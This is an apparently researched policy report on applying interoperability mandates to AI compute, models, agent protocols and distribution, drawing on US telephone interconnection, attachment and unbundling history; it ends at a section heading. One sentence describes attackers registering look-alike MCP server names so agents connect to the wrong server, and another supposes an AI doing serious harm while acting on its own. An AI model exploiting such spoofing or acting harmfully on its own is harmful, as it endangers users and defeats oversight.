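# Which layer of the AI stack an interoperability mandate should target

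## Interoperability mandates and the layers of the AI stack

An interoperability mandate is a legal duty on a firm to let other firms' products connect to or work with its own. Telephone companies have had such duties for decades, and governments have begun to impose them on AI companies. AI products come from a chain of suppliers, which the industry calls the "stack". Each level of the chain is a layer, with chips at the bottom and the user's phone at the top. A lawmaker who wants to help newcomers compete has to decide which layer to open.

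A thirty-person firm that has built a good AI assistant needs four things from other companies. It needs chips, which at its size it will rent. It needs a model, the trained program that does the reading and reasoning, and it will probably buy access to one from a company that spent heavily on training. To do more than talk, the assistant needs access to booking systems, calendars and bank accounts. Customers must also be able to summon it on a phone as easily as the assistant that came with the phone. Four companies may control these four things, or one company may control several, and any of them may sell a rival assistant. Regulators would call the small firm the entrant, and each established company that controls something it needs an incumbent. An order that opens one layer, such as the phone, does little for an entrant that is shut out of another, such as chips.

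### The four layers in late 2026

Compute is the chips and cloud services on which developers train and run AI models. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, data-centre operators install the chips in racks of servers, and cloud providers sell AI developers access to that computing power. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives Nvidia a 90 percent share, but that figure dates from 2023 and covers only graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, whose supply is growing fast. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimated that shipments of Google's chip, the TPU, doubled in computing power between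 the second and third quarters of 2026. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that cloud firms were turning to smaller chip makers such as AMD even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

Three companies dominate the market for rented computing power. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, and no other company took more than 4 percent. Over the previous year, Amazon's share had fallen by three points and Google's had risen by three. SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered the top ten.

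Companies that own AI chips do not necessarily rent them out. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also found that Google held the most, thanks to its TPUs. Meta is among the four largest owners but does not appear in Synergy's cloud ranking, so some of this capacity is probably not for rent.

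Models are the second layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell some of the leading ones, and outside firms usually reach them through a model API, which lets their software send requests to a model hosted by its developer. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run. This layer is more competitive than compute. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The OECD also tracks which models offer the best performance for a given price. A model typically stays in that group for only a few months, and the number of developers with a model in it rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and one risk it lists is selective access, in which a developer keeps its most capable model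 for favoured customers.

The third layer, agent protocols, is the newest. An AI agent is software that uses a model to take actions for a user, such as buying things or sending messages. An agent protocol is a shared format for connecting agents to tools, services or other agents. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to link agents to tools. The owner of a calendar or database runs a small program, an MCP server, that offers its functions in a standard format, so agents can use them regardless of the underlying model. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats the two as complementary parts of one system, governed by an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation.

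Market shares mean little at this layer because any firm may adopt the formats. But a firm can still withhold its own service. A shop that runs no MCP server and blocks outside agents stays closed to them even if the protocol is open. Openness also creates security risks. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes attackers who register a server under a name very close to a legitimate one, so that an agent connects to the wrong server.

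The distribution layer consists of the phones, operating systems and apps through which people reach an assistant. Apple's iOS and Google's Android run nearly all the world's smartphones, and Meta owns WhatsApp and Messenger. The owner of a phone's operating system decides which assistant is the default and which device functions other companies may use. The EU has already issued orders on Android and WhatsApp.

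Google operates at all of these layers. It designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models, wrote A2A and controls Android. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that regulators should study the dependencies between layers, not only the market for models, because several models may rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. If the thirty-person firm could choose among ten models that all ran on one company's cloud, it would have less choice than it seemed.

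### Five kinds of duty

"Opening" a system can mean several things, and they differ in how much the incumbent hands over.

| Duty | What the incumbent must do | On a telephone network | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | Link its network to a rival's, so that the users of each can reach the users of the other | Carry calls to and from the rival's customers | Let a rival's agents exchange requests with its own |
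| Unbundling | Rent separate parts of its network or system to rivals | Rent out the wire into a home without the phone service | Rent out chips without its own cloud software |
| Resale | Sell its finished service wholesale, for a rival to sell on | Supply phone service that the rival sells under its own brand | Supply model access that the rival sells under its own brand |
| Data portability | Hand over a customer's data in a form that another supplier can use | Nearest equivalent: let the customer keep the phone number | Export a user's conversation history |
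| Common technical standard | Use a format that other firms also use | Use the same plugs and signals | Support MCP |

An entrant that relies on interconnection has built a whole network and lacks only the link to other networks' customers. An entrant that relies on unbundling builds part of a network and rents the rest, so it can still offer something better than the incumbent does. A reseller can change little besides the price, the brand and the customer service.

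Data portability gives customers the right to take their data to an entrant. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to supply personal data in "structured, commonly used, machine-readable" formats. This removes only part of the difficulty of switching suppliers. Marciniak points out that a business settling into one supplier's system adapts its workflows, security processes and staff skills as well as its data, and an export file carries only the data.

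A common standard does not require a platform owner to admit other companies' products. In *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*, a study of EU competition cases, Landis, Bietti and Park (2025) separate technical interoperation (whether an app can run on a phone) from interoperability policy (whether the platform owner allows it). A mandate that covers only technical interoperation can leave an entrant with a compatible product that the platform owner refuses.

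Policy papers on AI also use "interoperability" to mean consistency between the rules of different countries or standards bodies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this regulatory interoperability from technical interoperability, which connects systems. Mandates on firms concern the technical kind.

Connections also differ in what they join. Landis and colleagues call interoperation horizontal when it joins similar products that compete for the same users, such as two messaging services, and vertical when it joins a platform to products that run on it, such as a phone and its apps. Phones and apps are complements, meaning that people want them together, so a phone maker gains from good apps and will open up to most of them without being required to. A leading messaging service has no such reason to connect to a smaller rival, since the connection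 removes one reason to join the leader.

The hard case combines the two relationships. The thirty-person firm's assistant makes the phone it runs on more useful, but it also competes with the phone maker's own assistant. Landis and colleagues found the same pattern in payment apps, where the platform's product had exclusive use of hardware that rivals needed. They regard outsiders in that position as especially vulnerable, because their competitor also decides whether they get access and has to do the engineering to provide it.

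### What the drafters of a mandate have to settle

One existing interoperability mandate comes from Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, which made the networking equipment that links servers in data centres. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that the European Commission cleared the deal, completed in 2020, without conditions. China's competition authority approved it only after Nvidia agreed to keep its products interoperable, supply them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, protect other firms' confidential information and keep its processor and networking teams apart.

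Drafters first have to say who a mandate binds. The Chinese conditions bind one company because of one merger, while the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds a class of companies called gatekeepers. These are large platforms that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach users.

The next consideration is the interface and how much work the incumbent must do on it. In its 2004 decision against Microsoft, the Commission required the company to disclose its protocol specifications. Landis and colleagues found 14 EU cases with an interoperability mandate over digital technology. In those where they found no security dispute, the firm only had to disclose information, avoid worsening existing connections, or both. A duty to build a new connection costs more and leads to more disputes.

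The access price is what a rival pays the incumbent for the connection or the rented part. A "fair and reasonable" standard does not specify that price. In what regulators call a margin squeeze, the incumbent sets its own retail price just above the access price, so that an efficient rival cannot cover its costs. Even a modest access price can shut an entrant out this way.

A mandate also needs a rule about who may be refused, and incumbents usually defend refusals on security grounds. In its dispute with the games company Epic, Google told the US Supreme Court that the rival app stores it had to accommodate "might be full of harmful content". Landis and colleagues concede this, but note that personal computers let people install almost anything while games consoles allow very little, and that the makers' choices explain the gap better than any difference in the machines' security. A rule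 on refusals therefore has to define what counts as a good reason and who judges it.

Finally, someone has to monitor compliance with a mandate. China's authority kept that role for itself and has reportedly opened a case on whether Nvidia broke its commitments.

### Five questions for every layer

Whether a mandate of this kind would work at a given layer depends on the answers to five questions.

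1. Is there a lasting bottleneck? A bottleneck is a facility that rivals need and cannot practicably duplicate. A mandate can take years to write and enforce, so an advantage that lasts a few months hardly justifies one.
2. Can a regulator specify the access and check it from outside? The usual standard is equal access: the same terms and quality that the incumbent's own services receive. Somebody without the incumbent's inside knowledge must be able to tell whether rivals are getting it.
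3. Can a regulator set a price that keeps investment going? If the price is too low, the incumbent has little reason to build more and entrants have little reason to build their own. If it is too high, nobody enters.
4. How could the incumbent evade the duty? A margin squeeze is one way. Another is non-price discrimination, which means giving rivals slower, worse or less documented access than the incumbent gives itself.
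5. Who can see and stop harmful use afterwards? Safety oversight is the ability to know who is using an AI system, see harmful use, stop it and trace it later. A company that hosts a model has some of that ability now, and a mandate may move it to another firm, split it among several or remove it.

Telecommunications is the natural place to look for answers to the first four questions, because it has the longest record of such duties. Regulators have tried interconnection, unbundling and resale, and enough time has passed to see which entrants survived and how incumbents responded. Faveri and colleagues also use telecommunications as one of their four comparison cases for AI.

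The comparison with telephone networks has limits. AI changes much faster: Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, whereas a copper wire into a house could serve for decades. Computing power is also scarce, and a chip in use by a rival is unavailable to its owner. And an AI system can help someone do serious harm, or do it while acting on its own, a concern that rented telephone lines never raised.

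## Telephone interconnection and attached equipment in the United States

Alexander Graham Bell's patent on the telephone receiver expired on 30 January 1894, and independent companies rushed into a business that had been exclusive to the Bell System, the group of companies later headed by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). Noam counts 199 new entrants in 1895 and 508 in 1900 in *From Liberalization to Open Networks*. Many went to places Bell had not served. Mueller (1997) reports in *Universal Service* that in 1884 Bell had exchanges, the switching offices that connect a town's lines to one another, in only 52 of the more than 7,000 incorporated towns with fewer than 10,000 people.

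Some of the newcomers asked Bell for interconnection. Late in 1894 the manager of the independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange so that his customers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. Bell's national management told its local companies to refuse all such requests. An exchange in Waukesha, Wisconsin, got around the refusal by subscribing to Bell's long-distance service like any other customer and wiring that line into its own switchboard. When Bell threatened to remove the telephone, the exchange won an injunction.

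The law elsewhere gave the independents little help. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that railroads must serve the public without discrimination but owed no such duty to other carriers. By 1897 the independents had largely stopped asking for interconnection. They had come to think of their companies as a national movement that would replace Bell, and they did not want to share their subscribers with Bell.

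### Why the larger network refuses

To see what Bell stood to lose, suppose a town has 100 telephone users, 90 on a large network and 10 on a small one, and a newcomer is choosing between them.

| People within reach | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Existing user, no link | 89 | 9 |
| Existing user, with a link | 99 | 99 |
| Newcomer, no link | 90 | 10 |
| Newcomer, with a link | 100 | 100 |

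A link benefits both groups of customers, since each of the 90 users can call 10 more people and each of the 10 users can call 90 more. It does not benefit the owner of the large network. If the newcomer will pay ten cents a month for each person within reach, then without a link the large network is worth $9 a month to the newcomer and the small one $1, so the large network can charge up to $8 more and still win the customer. With a link, both are worth $10 and the large network loses its $8 advantage. It also cannot easily charge for the extra dollar of value the link creates, because its rival now sells access to the same 100 people. If the town had split 50 to 50, neither owner would have had an advantage to protect.

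The example treats every subscriber as equally worth calling, which Mueller argues was not the case. Access to one person is no substitute for access to another, and about 95 percent of calls at the time went less than fifty miles. A farmer wanted to call the neighbours, the doctor and the nearest market town, so an independent that signed up those people could beat a national network in that district.

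Mueller calls this rivalry between unconnected networks "access competition" and credits it with spreading the telephone across the country. Customers were reluctant to leave a network they had joined, so each side hurried to sign up people without telephones and kept the price of a line low to attract them. Each side also built its own long-distance lines. With a link to Bell, the Mt. Sterling exchange would have had no reason to build a competing line to Lexington. By Mueller's count, the number of exchanges rose from about 1,500 at the start of 1894 to about 10,300 in 1907, and Bell more than tripled the number of its own exchanges. In 1920, nearly 39 percent of American farms had a telephone, compared with 30 percent of all households.

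These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the refusal to connect. New companies would have entered once the patents expired under any interconnection rule. Mueller's own comparison of states gives his argument modest support: the independents' share of telephones in 1907 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in farm telephone ownership in 1920, while farm values account for about 29 percent.

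Divided service also inconvenienced customers. In Louisville in 1910, about 2,900 of 16,000 subscribers paid for two telephones. The Hotel Oregon in Portland had one company's telephones in its 400 rooms and Bell's only in its public areas, so guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call a Bell subscriber. Bell refused to connect the two switchboards, which stood in the same room, until the state's railroad commission ordered it to.

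Orders of this kind could hurt the incumbent badly. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, the state commission made Bell open its long-distance lines to the independent's subscribers, with a surcharge for those who did not also subscribe to Bell. Over the next four years, local customers gradually left Bell's exchange until it closed. In nearby Janesville, where the commission ordered a link for both local and long-distance calls, market shares held steady. Bell had argued that a forced link would let a rival sell the benefits of Bell's network without paying for them, and the outcome in La Crosse lent that argument some support.

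### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust suit and a campaign in Washington for public ownership of the telephone system. On 19 December AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised in a letter to the attorney general that the company would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independent telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges.

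AT&T carefully limited its third promise. The offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, which left out nearly all calls. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay the normal toll plus a ten-cent surcharge on each call, at least twice the surcharge that state commissions usually allowed. Every call had to travel over Bell's long-distance lines. Independent subscribers could call Bell subscribers but could not receive calls from them.

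Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the offer. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8 percent between 1912 and 1913, but by only 3 percent between 1915 and 1916. When the head of Buffalo's independent company asked for calls in both directions in 1914, Kingsbury refused, and a complaint to the Justice Department was unsuccessful.

Bell's promise to stop buying rivals restrained it for a few years. Then the Justice Department began approving swaps, in which Bell and an independent traded territories and each kept a local monopoly. City councils and voters often supported these deals because they wanted one telephone that reached everybody. In 1921 Congress allowed mergers with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which approved 271 of 274 requests by 1934, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised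 Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Bell had about half the country's telephones in 1907 and 83 percent in 1939.

### MCI and the essential-facilities test

Mueller observes that once an incumbent reaches nearly everyone, it is close to impossible to start a rival network that doesn't connect to it. The independents' strategy therefore could not have been repeated against AT&T. When MCI began selling long-distance service in competition with AT&T, it could build its own radio links between cities, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach the customers at each end. AT&T refused to connect it, and MCI sued in 1974.

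A jury found for MCI, and with the tripling that antitrust law provides, the judgment came to $1.8 billion. AT&T appealed, and the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983) became the standard statement of the essential-facilities test. The account in Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* lists four conditions that a plaintiff has to prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
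2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

Bell controlled the local networks, and MCI could not have wired every city's homes and offices a second time. Together, these first two conditions describe a bottleneck. AT&T refused to connect MCI and showed no business or technical reason why it could not.

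A court can use the test to decide whether a refusal is unlawful, but the test does not set a price or quality standard for access. Litigation is also slow. The appeal court upheld the finding on interconnection but ordered a new trial on damages, and MCI's award fell to about $113 million in 1985, eleven years after it sued. In a 2004 case against the telephone company Verizon, the Supreme Court declined to adopt or reject the doctrine behind the test, writing "We have never recognized such a doctrine", according to the technology-policy blog Project DISCO. The justices reasoned in part that a regulator already had the power to order access, so antitrust courts had little to add.

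### The 1996 Act and the price of completing a call

Congress had given regulators that power in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Section 251 of the Act puts heavier duties on companies with more control. Every telecommunications carrier must interconnect with others, directly or indirectly. Every local telephone company, including new entrants, must also let customers keep their numbers when they switch and must agree on payment for calls that pass between networks. The heaviest duties fall on the incumbent local companies, most of them descendants of Bell. They must let other carriers connect at any technically feasible point, with the same quality they give themselves, at just and reasonable rates. They must also rent out parts of their networks, a duty with a troubled history. If two companies cannot agree on terms, a state commission arbitrates.

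A call from one network to another uses both, but the caller pays only their own phone company. Under the reciprocal compensation rules of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, that company pays the other for completing the call, and in the late 1990s it usually paid by the minute. If the two companies' customers call each other about equally, the payments cancel out and the fee hardly matters.

Entrants soon saw that they could choose customers who only received calls. Internet providers fit this description, because people in those years reached the internet by dialling a local number and staying on the line, sometimes for hours, and the providers did not call them back. An entrant that served an internet provider therefore collected a fee on every incoming minute and owed almost nothing in return. The providers' own lines were also cheap. Galbi (2000), an economist at the Federal Communications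 Commission (FCC), explains in *Transforming the Structure of Network Interconnection and Transport* that the FCC had treated internet providers as ordinary end users since 1983, so they could buy lines at a flat rate and avoid the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid.

If the fee was half a cent a minute, a household that spent 30 hours (1,800 minutes) a month online would leave its telephone company owing the entrant $9, quite possibly half of what the household paid for its line. An entrant could give the internet provider free lines, or even a share of the fee, and still make money. According to the FCC in 2001, entrants on average received eighteen times as much traffic as they sent and billed about $2 billion a year, about 90 percent of it for internet calls.

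The FCC took years to fix this. In 1999 it ruled that internet calls were largely interstate and therefore outside the Act's payment scheme, but it left existing state decisions in force, and a federal court threw out the ruling the next year. In April 2001 it capped the fee for these calls at 0.15 cents a minute, falling in steps to 0.07 cents, which cut the household's $9 to $1.26. It presumed traffic was internet traffic when a company received more than three minutes for each minute it sent. An incumbent could pay the low rate only if it offered to accept the same rate for all the local calls it received, which stopped incumbents from paying little for internet calls while charging a lot for ordinary ones. A court rejected the FCC's legal reasoning in 2002 but left the caps in place. In 2011 the FCC began to phase out most such fees, so that each network would recover its costs from its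 own customers.

The entrants had broken no rule. State commissions had approved the fees for ordinary conversations, and because the fees exceeded the real cost of a long call, companies went into the business of receiving calls. A wrong price can attract entry that does customers little good, and a regulator may not correct the price in time to prevent it.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The modems that dialled those internet providers plugged straight into the telephone line, which was against the rules for most of Bell's history. AT&T's tariffs, the documents in which it filed its prices and conditions with the regulator, banned any device "not furnished by the telephone company". A customer who attached one could lose service.

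The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. At FCC hearings in 1950, AT&T argued that it distorted speech, so anyone in the country might receive a bad call from someone using it, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. The FCC sided with AT&T. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

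The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its staff, its equipment or other users. AT&T drafted the new wording itself and continued to prohibit devices that connected its network to another system.

Telephone companies applied that prohibition to the Carterfone, a device invented by Thomas Carter of Texas that linked the telephone network to the two-way radios firms used to reach workers in the field. The radio operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched the radio between sending and receiving as the caller spoke and stopped. It was not wired into Bell's network. Carter's company made about 4,500 between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers not to use them. He sued under antitrust law, and the courts referred the question to the FCC.

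Beyond its objections to the Carterfone itself, AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole telephone system needed absolute control over every part of it. It said that if outside equipment were attached, nobody would be clearly responsible for faults, and outside manufacturers would resist any network improvements that made their products obsolete.

The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected all of this. The commissioners agreed with their hearing examiner that the Carterfone did not harm the network, and noted that AT&T allowed its own interconnecting devices. They struck down the tariff because it banned "harmless as well as harmful devices". Telephone companies could still refuse equipment that did damage and set reasonable technical standards. They could change those standards when they improved the network, and outside manufacturers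 would have to adapt. The Supreme Court of California later read the decision to mean that a company had to show actual or probable harm, not just possible harm, to justify a ban.

### AT&T's protective boxes

The FCC invited the telephone companies to propose the new rules rather than writing them itself. Under AT&T's proposal, customers could now connect their own equipment, but the company kept much of the control. A direct electrical connection required a "connecting arrangement", a protective device supplied by the telephone company. Dialling and other signals that control the network also had to come from the company's equipment. Because an ordinary telephone sends such signals, customers still could not replace the telephone itself.

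The FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let these terms take effect on 1 January 1969 without approving them. The commissioners reasoned that Carterfone concerned devices added to the system, not replacements for parts of it. Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone opinion, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electricity company that insisted on a monopoly on toasters and television sets, and complained that a victory won in public was easily lost in "the dark backrooms of practical implementation".

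The boxes put rivals at a disadvantage even when they worked perfectly. A customer who chose a rival's switchboard or modem also needed a box from AT&T, the rival's main competitor, while a customer who chose AT&T's equipment did not. By 1974 there were nearly one hundred kinds of connecting arrangement, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE is customer-premises equipment). Rival manufacturers complained that cheaper and better alternatives existed. Customers bought outside equipment anyway, and by July 1978 they were using 1.16 million of the boxes.

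### What harm did outside equipment do?

Some of the danger from attached equipment was real. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences told the FCC in 1970 that AT&T's limits on the power and shape of signals were reasonable, since signals outside them could interfere with other people's calls. It also found that uncontrolled connection could expose the network and the people working on it to dangerous voltages. The panel considered protective devices and a certification programme for equipment as ways to control the risk.

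There was much less evidence of damage in practice. In April 1973 state regulators, who mostly opposed the FCC's policy, published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and announced that this equipment had lowered the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that it had found no statistically meaningful difference in the same data between customers' own equipment and equipment that the telephone companies had supplied. The state regulators had counted faults, which is weak evidence of harm unless Bell's own telephones failed less often.

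The telephone companies' worry had some basis, as an answering machine made by Phonemate showed. The machine ran on four batteries. AT&T demanded a connecting arrangement, and the FCC litigated on the assumption that four batteries could do no harm. But a design mistake meant that the machine could do harm in some circumstances. The companies settled by putting protective circuitry, supplied by AT&T, inside every machine. Other manufacturers learned from this that they could build such protection into their own products.

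### Registration under Part 68

In October 1975 the FCC replaced the mandatory boxes with a registration programme, set out in Part 68 of its rules. The technical specifications and procedures ran to 112 pages. After a manufacturer showed that a model met the specifications and registered it once, any customer could plug in a unit of that model without the telephone company's box. A manufacturer that found registration too burdensome could keep selling equipment for use with a box. The telephone companies had to register their own equipment on the same terms, although the FCC exempted almost everything they had already installed.

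Telephone companies and state commissions challenged the FCC's programme in court. Besides safety, the states were concerned about losing income. They let telephone companies overcharge for office switchboards and extension telephones to keep basic home service cheap, and competition would reduce that income. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The judges pointed out that states could still pay for cheap home service by charging more for services without competition. They described the companies' position as an attempt to keep "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. They also noted that the FCC had simplified the programme at the companies' suggestion, which by the companies' figures cut its cost by about $250 million.

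The industry made one more attempt in 1977, when the chairman of United Telecommunications, a large independent telephone company, proposed that basic service always include one telephone that the telephone company owned and maintained. The FCC declined to adopt the proposal in August 1978. The full right of attachment came nearly twenty years after Carter's first sales and about ten years after he won.

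After registration began, many manufacturers sold answering machines, cordless telephones, fax machines and modems. Cheaper electronics also contributed, but registration let manufacturers reach customers without AT&T's connecting device. The dial-up internet grew through modems that people bought in shops and plugged into the wall. Since 2001, an industry body called the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments has published the technical criteria for attached equipment, which the FCC presumes valid unless someone appeals.

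### An interface that outsiders can test

Registration lasted because its rules covered only what a device might do to the line, including its voltages, its signal strength, and how it behaved when it failed. A laboratory could measure all of that without access to AT&T's network or records, and the results applied to every unit of the model. The telephone company did not have to build anything new for each rival or sell it anything, so there was no access price to dispute. The company's own telephones had to meet the same specifications, so it could not tighten them only for rivals.

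Links between competing networks are harder to govern, since the two companies must exchange calls and payments for as long as both exist. Kingsbury's offer failed because of its terms, and the 1996 duties let entrants profit from a badly set fee. The law still had to require such links, because MCI could not have reached its customers without one. But a duty to interconnect needs a regulator that continually monitors prices and traffic and can change the terms quickly.

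In both kinds of case, the outcome depended on who wrote the conditions. AT&T wrote them in 1913, 1957 and 1968, and each time it kept most of what it had appeared to give up. The boxes disappeared only when the FCC wrote the specifications itself. Under the FCC's reasoning in Carterfone, an AI incumbent could refuse a harmful connection if it could identify the harm and someone else could check it. Google's role in certifying rival assistants on its own phones therefore matters.

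The telephone precedent is strongest for a connection as narrow and stable as the telephone plug. A telephone worked the same way ten years after it left the factory, so one test was enough. But a software update can change an AI assistant's behaviour overnight, and a certificate issued before the update would not cover the change.

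## Network unbundling in the United States, 1996 to 2005

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also let an entrant build part of a telephone network and rent the rest from the incumbent. Section 251(c)(3) of title 47 of the U.S. Code requires incumbent local companies to give any carrier that asks "nondiscriminatory access to network elements on an unbundled basis", wherever that is technically feasible. Congress gave the FCC six months to choose the elements. The FCC had to consider whether access to a proprietary element was "necessary" and whether refusing access to any other element would "impair" a rival's ability to offer the service it had planned. The Act defined neither word, and the FCC and the courts argued over "impair" for the next eight years.

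The FCC published its first list in August 1996. It had seven entries, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999) sets out:

- the local loop, which is the wire from the exchange to the customer's building
- the device that joins the loop to the wiring inside
- switching, which directs each call
- the lines between exchanges
- signalling networks and the databases that go with them
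- operations support systems, the software a phone company uses to take orders, send bills and schedule repairs
- operator services and directory assistance

State commissions could add more. Very little of a local telephone network was missing from the list.

### What a loop should cost

The Act called for "just and reasonable" rents based on cost, and it barred state commissions from setting them in traditional rate proceedings, which started from what a company had spent. The FCC chose a method called total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). A commission using TELRIC estimates the cost of providing the element with the most efficient technology currently available, then adds a reasonable share of common costs. The estimate uses the locations of the incumbent's exchanges but nothing else from its actual network.

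The two approaches can give quite different rents for the same wire. The numbers in this example are invented, but the size of the rents is realistic. The incumbent spent $1,600 on the loop, and a modern replacement would cost $1,000. Both calculations spread the cost over 20 years and allow a 10 percent return on half of it, the average amount still invested in the wire.

| Yearly cost of one loop | Historical cost | TELRIC |
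|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $80 | $50 |
| Return on investment | $80 | $50 |
| Maintenance | $56 | $32 |
| Share of overheads | $24 | $24 |
| Total | $240 | $156 |
| Rent per month | $20 | $13 |

At a rent of $20, the entrant pays for the incumbent's old equipment and any past mistakes, while at $13 the incumbent does not recover what it spent. Around the start of 2005, the average monthly rent for a loop was $11.93 in California, $12.12 in Arizona and $15.85 in Colorado. Within Colorado, rents ranged from $5.91 in the cheapest zone to $32.74 in the most expensive, mostly because rural wires are longer.

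The industry-wide gap between TELRIC and historical cost is less clear. The incumbents told the Supreme Court that their networks had cost $342 billion and that TELRIC valued them at $180 billion. In *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002), the justices found that the larger figure ignored depreciation. After depreciation, and with a generous allowance for working capital, it came to $188 billion. They also thought $180 billion was too low, because it covered only a basic network. TELRIC did not always favour entrants. New York's commission based its loop rents on fibre-optic cable, although rivals argued that cheaper copper was the efficient choice for voice calls. Yet incumbents tried to shorten the list of elements and entrants tried to lengthen it, as if both thought the rents were low.

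One alternative was the efficient component pricing rule, which sets the rent at the cost of the loop plus the profit the incumbent loses when a rival takes the customer. If the incumbent charges $32 a month for service, and the loop costs $13 and everything else $10, it loses $9 of profit with each customer, so the rent would be $22. The FCC rejected this rule because the $32 was a monopoly price, and a rent based on it would preserve the monopoly profit. This objection is strong for a copper loop, which would otherwise sit idle once the customer left, but weaker for a facility in short supply, such as an AI chip.

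The Supreme Court used an example to explain why low rents might encourage entrants to build. In it, the elements that nobody can sensibly duplicate rent for $100 and a switch rents for $10, so anyone can assemble the service for $110. An entrant with a better switch that costs only $7 can provide the service for $107, so it has a reason to install that switch. If the regulator raises the $100 rent by $10 to cover the incumbent's inefficiency, the entrant's cost rises to $117 and it stays out. The example depends on the entrant wanting to install its own switch, and most entrants found that they didn't need to.

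### UNE-P, the whole line for rent

An entrant could rent the loop, the switch and the connecting lines together and offer telephone service without owning any network. The industry called this combination the unbundled network element platform, or UNE-P. The incumbents objected that it was just resale at a lower wholesale price. They were largely right about the economics, but the Supreme Court allowed it in *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* because the Act let "any" carrier rent elements and did not require the carrier to own equipment. The Court also restored an FCC rule that stopped incumbents from separating elements that were already joined. The FCC had written the rule to keep incumbents from disconnecting a working line just to make a rival pay to reconnect it.

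UNE-P became the main way to enter the market for two reasons, the first of which was price. A reseller paid a wholesale rate derived from the incumbent's retail price. State commissions had long kept business rates high to subsidise rural and residential lines, so a reseller serving a business paid its share of the subsidy. An entrant that rented the same equipment as elements paid only the cost of providing them. In Arizona around 2005, that meant $12.12 for the loop and $2.58 for use of the switch, or $14.70 a month. The credit-rating firm Fitch called the business "regulatory arbitrage", according to Light Reading (2004).

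The second reason was the work involved in moving each customer. If the entrant had its own switch, a technician from the incumbent had to detach the customer's loop from the incumbent's switch, wire it to the entrant's and reassign the phone number at the same time. This was called a "hot cut". A mistake could leave the customer without a dial tone and give them a poor opinion of the entrant. Under UNE-P the loop stayed connected to the incumbent's switch, so no hot cut was needed.

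Entrants shifted quickly from resale to rented network elements. The FCC reported that resale fell from 43 percent of their lines in December 1999 to 18 percent in June 2003, and rented elements rose from 24 percent to 58 percent. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* reports, and summaries of them in the trade publication Converge Digest, show that UNE-P rose and then fell, while the rental of loops alone hardly changed.

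| Date | UNE-P lines (millions) | Rented loops without switching (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| June 2003 | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| June 2004 | 17.1 | 4.3 |
| June 2005 | 14.6 | 4.3 |
| June 2006 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| June 2007 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| December 2007 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The peak came in June 2004, the month in which a court ruling against the FCC's switching rule took effect.

### Three lists, three defeats

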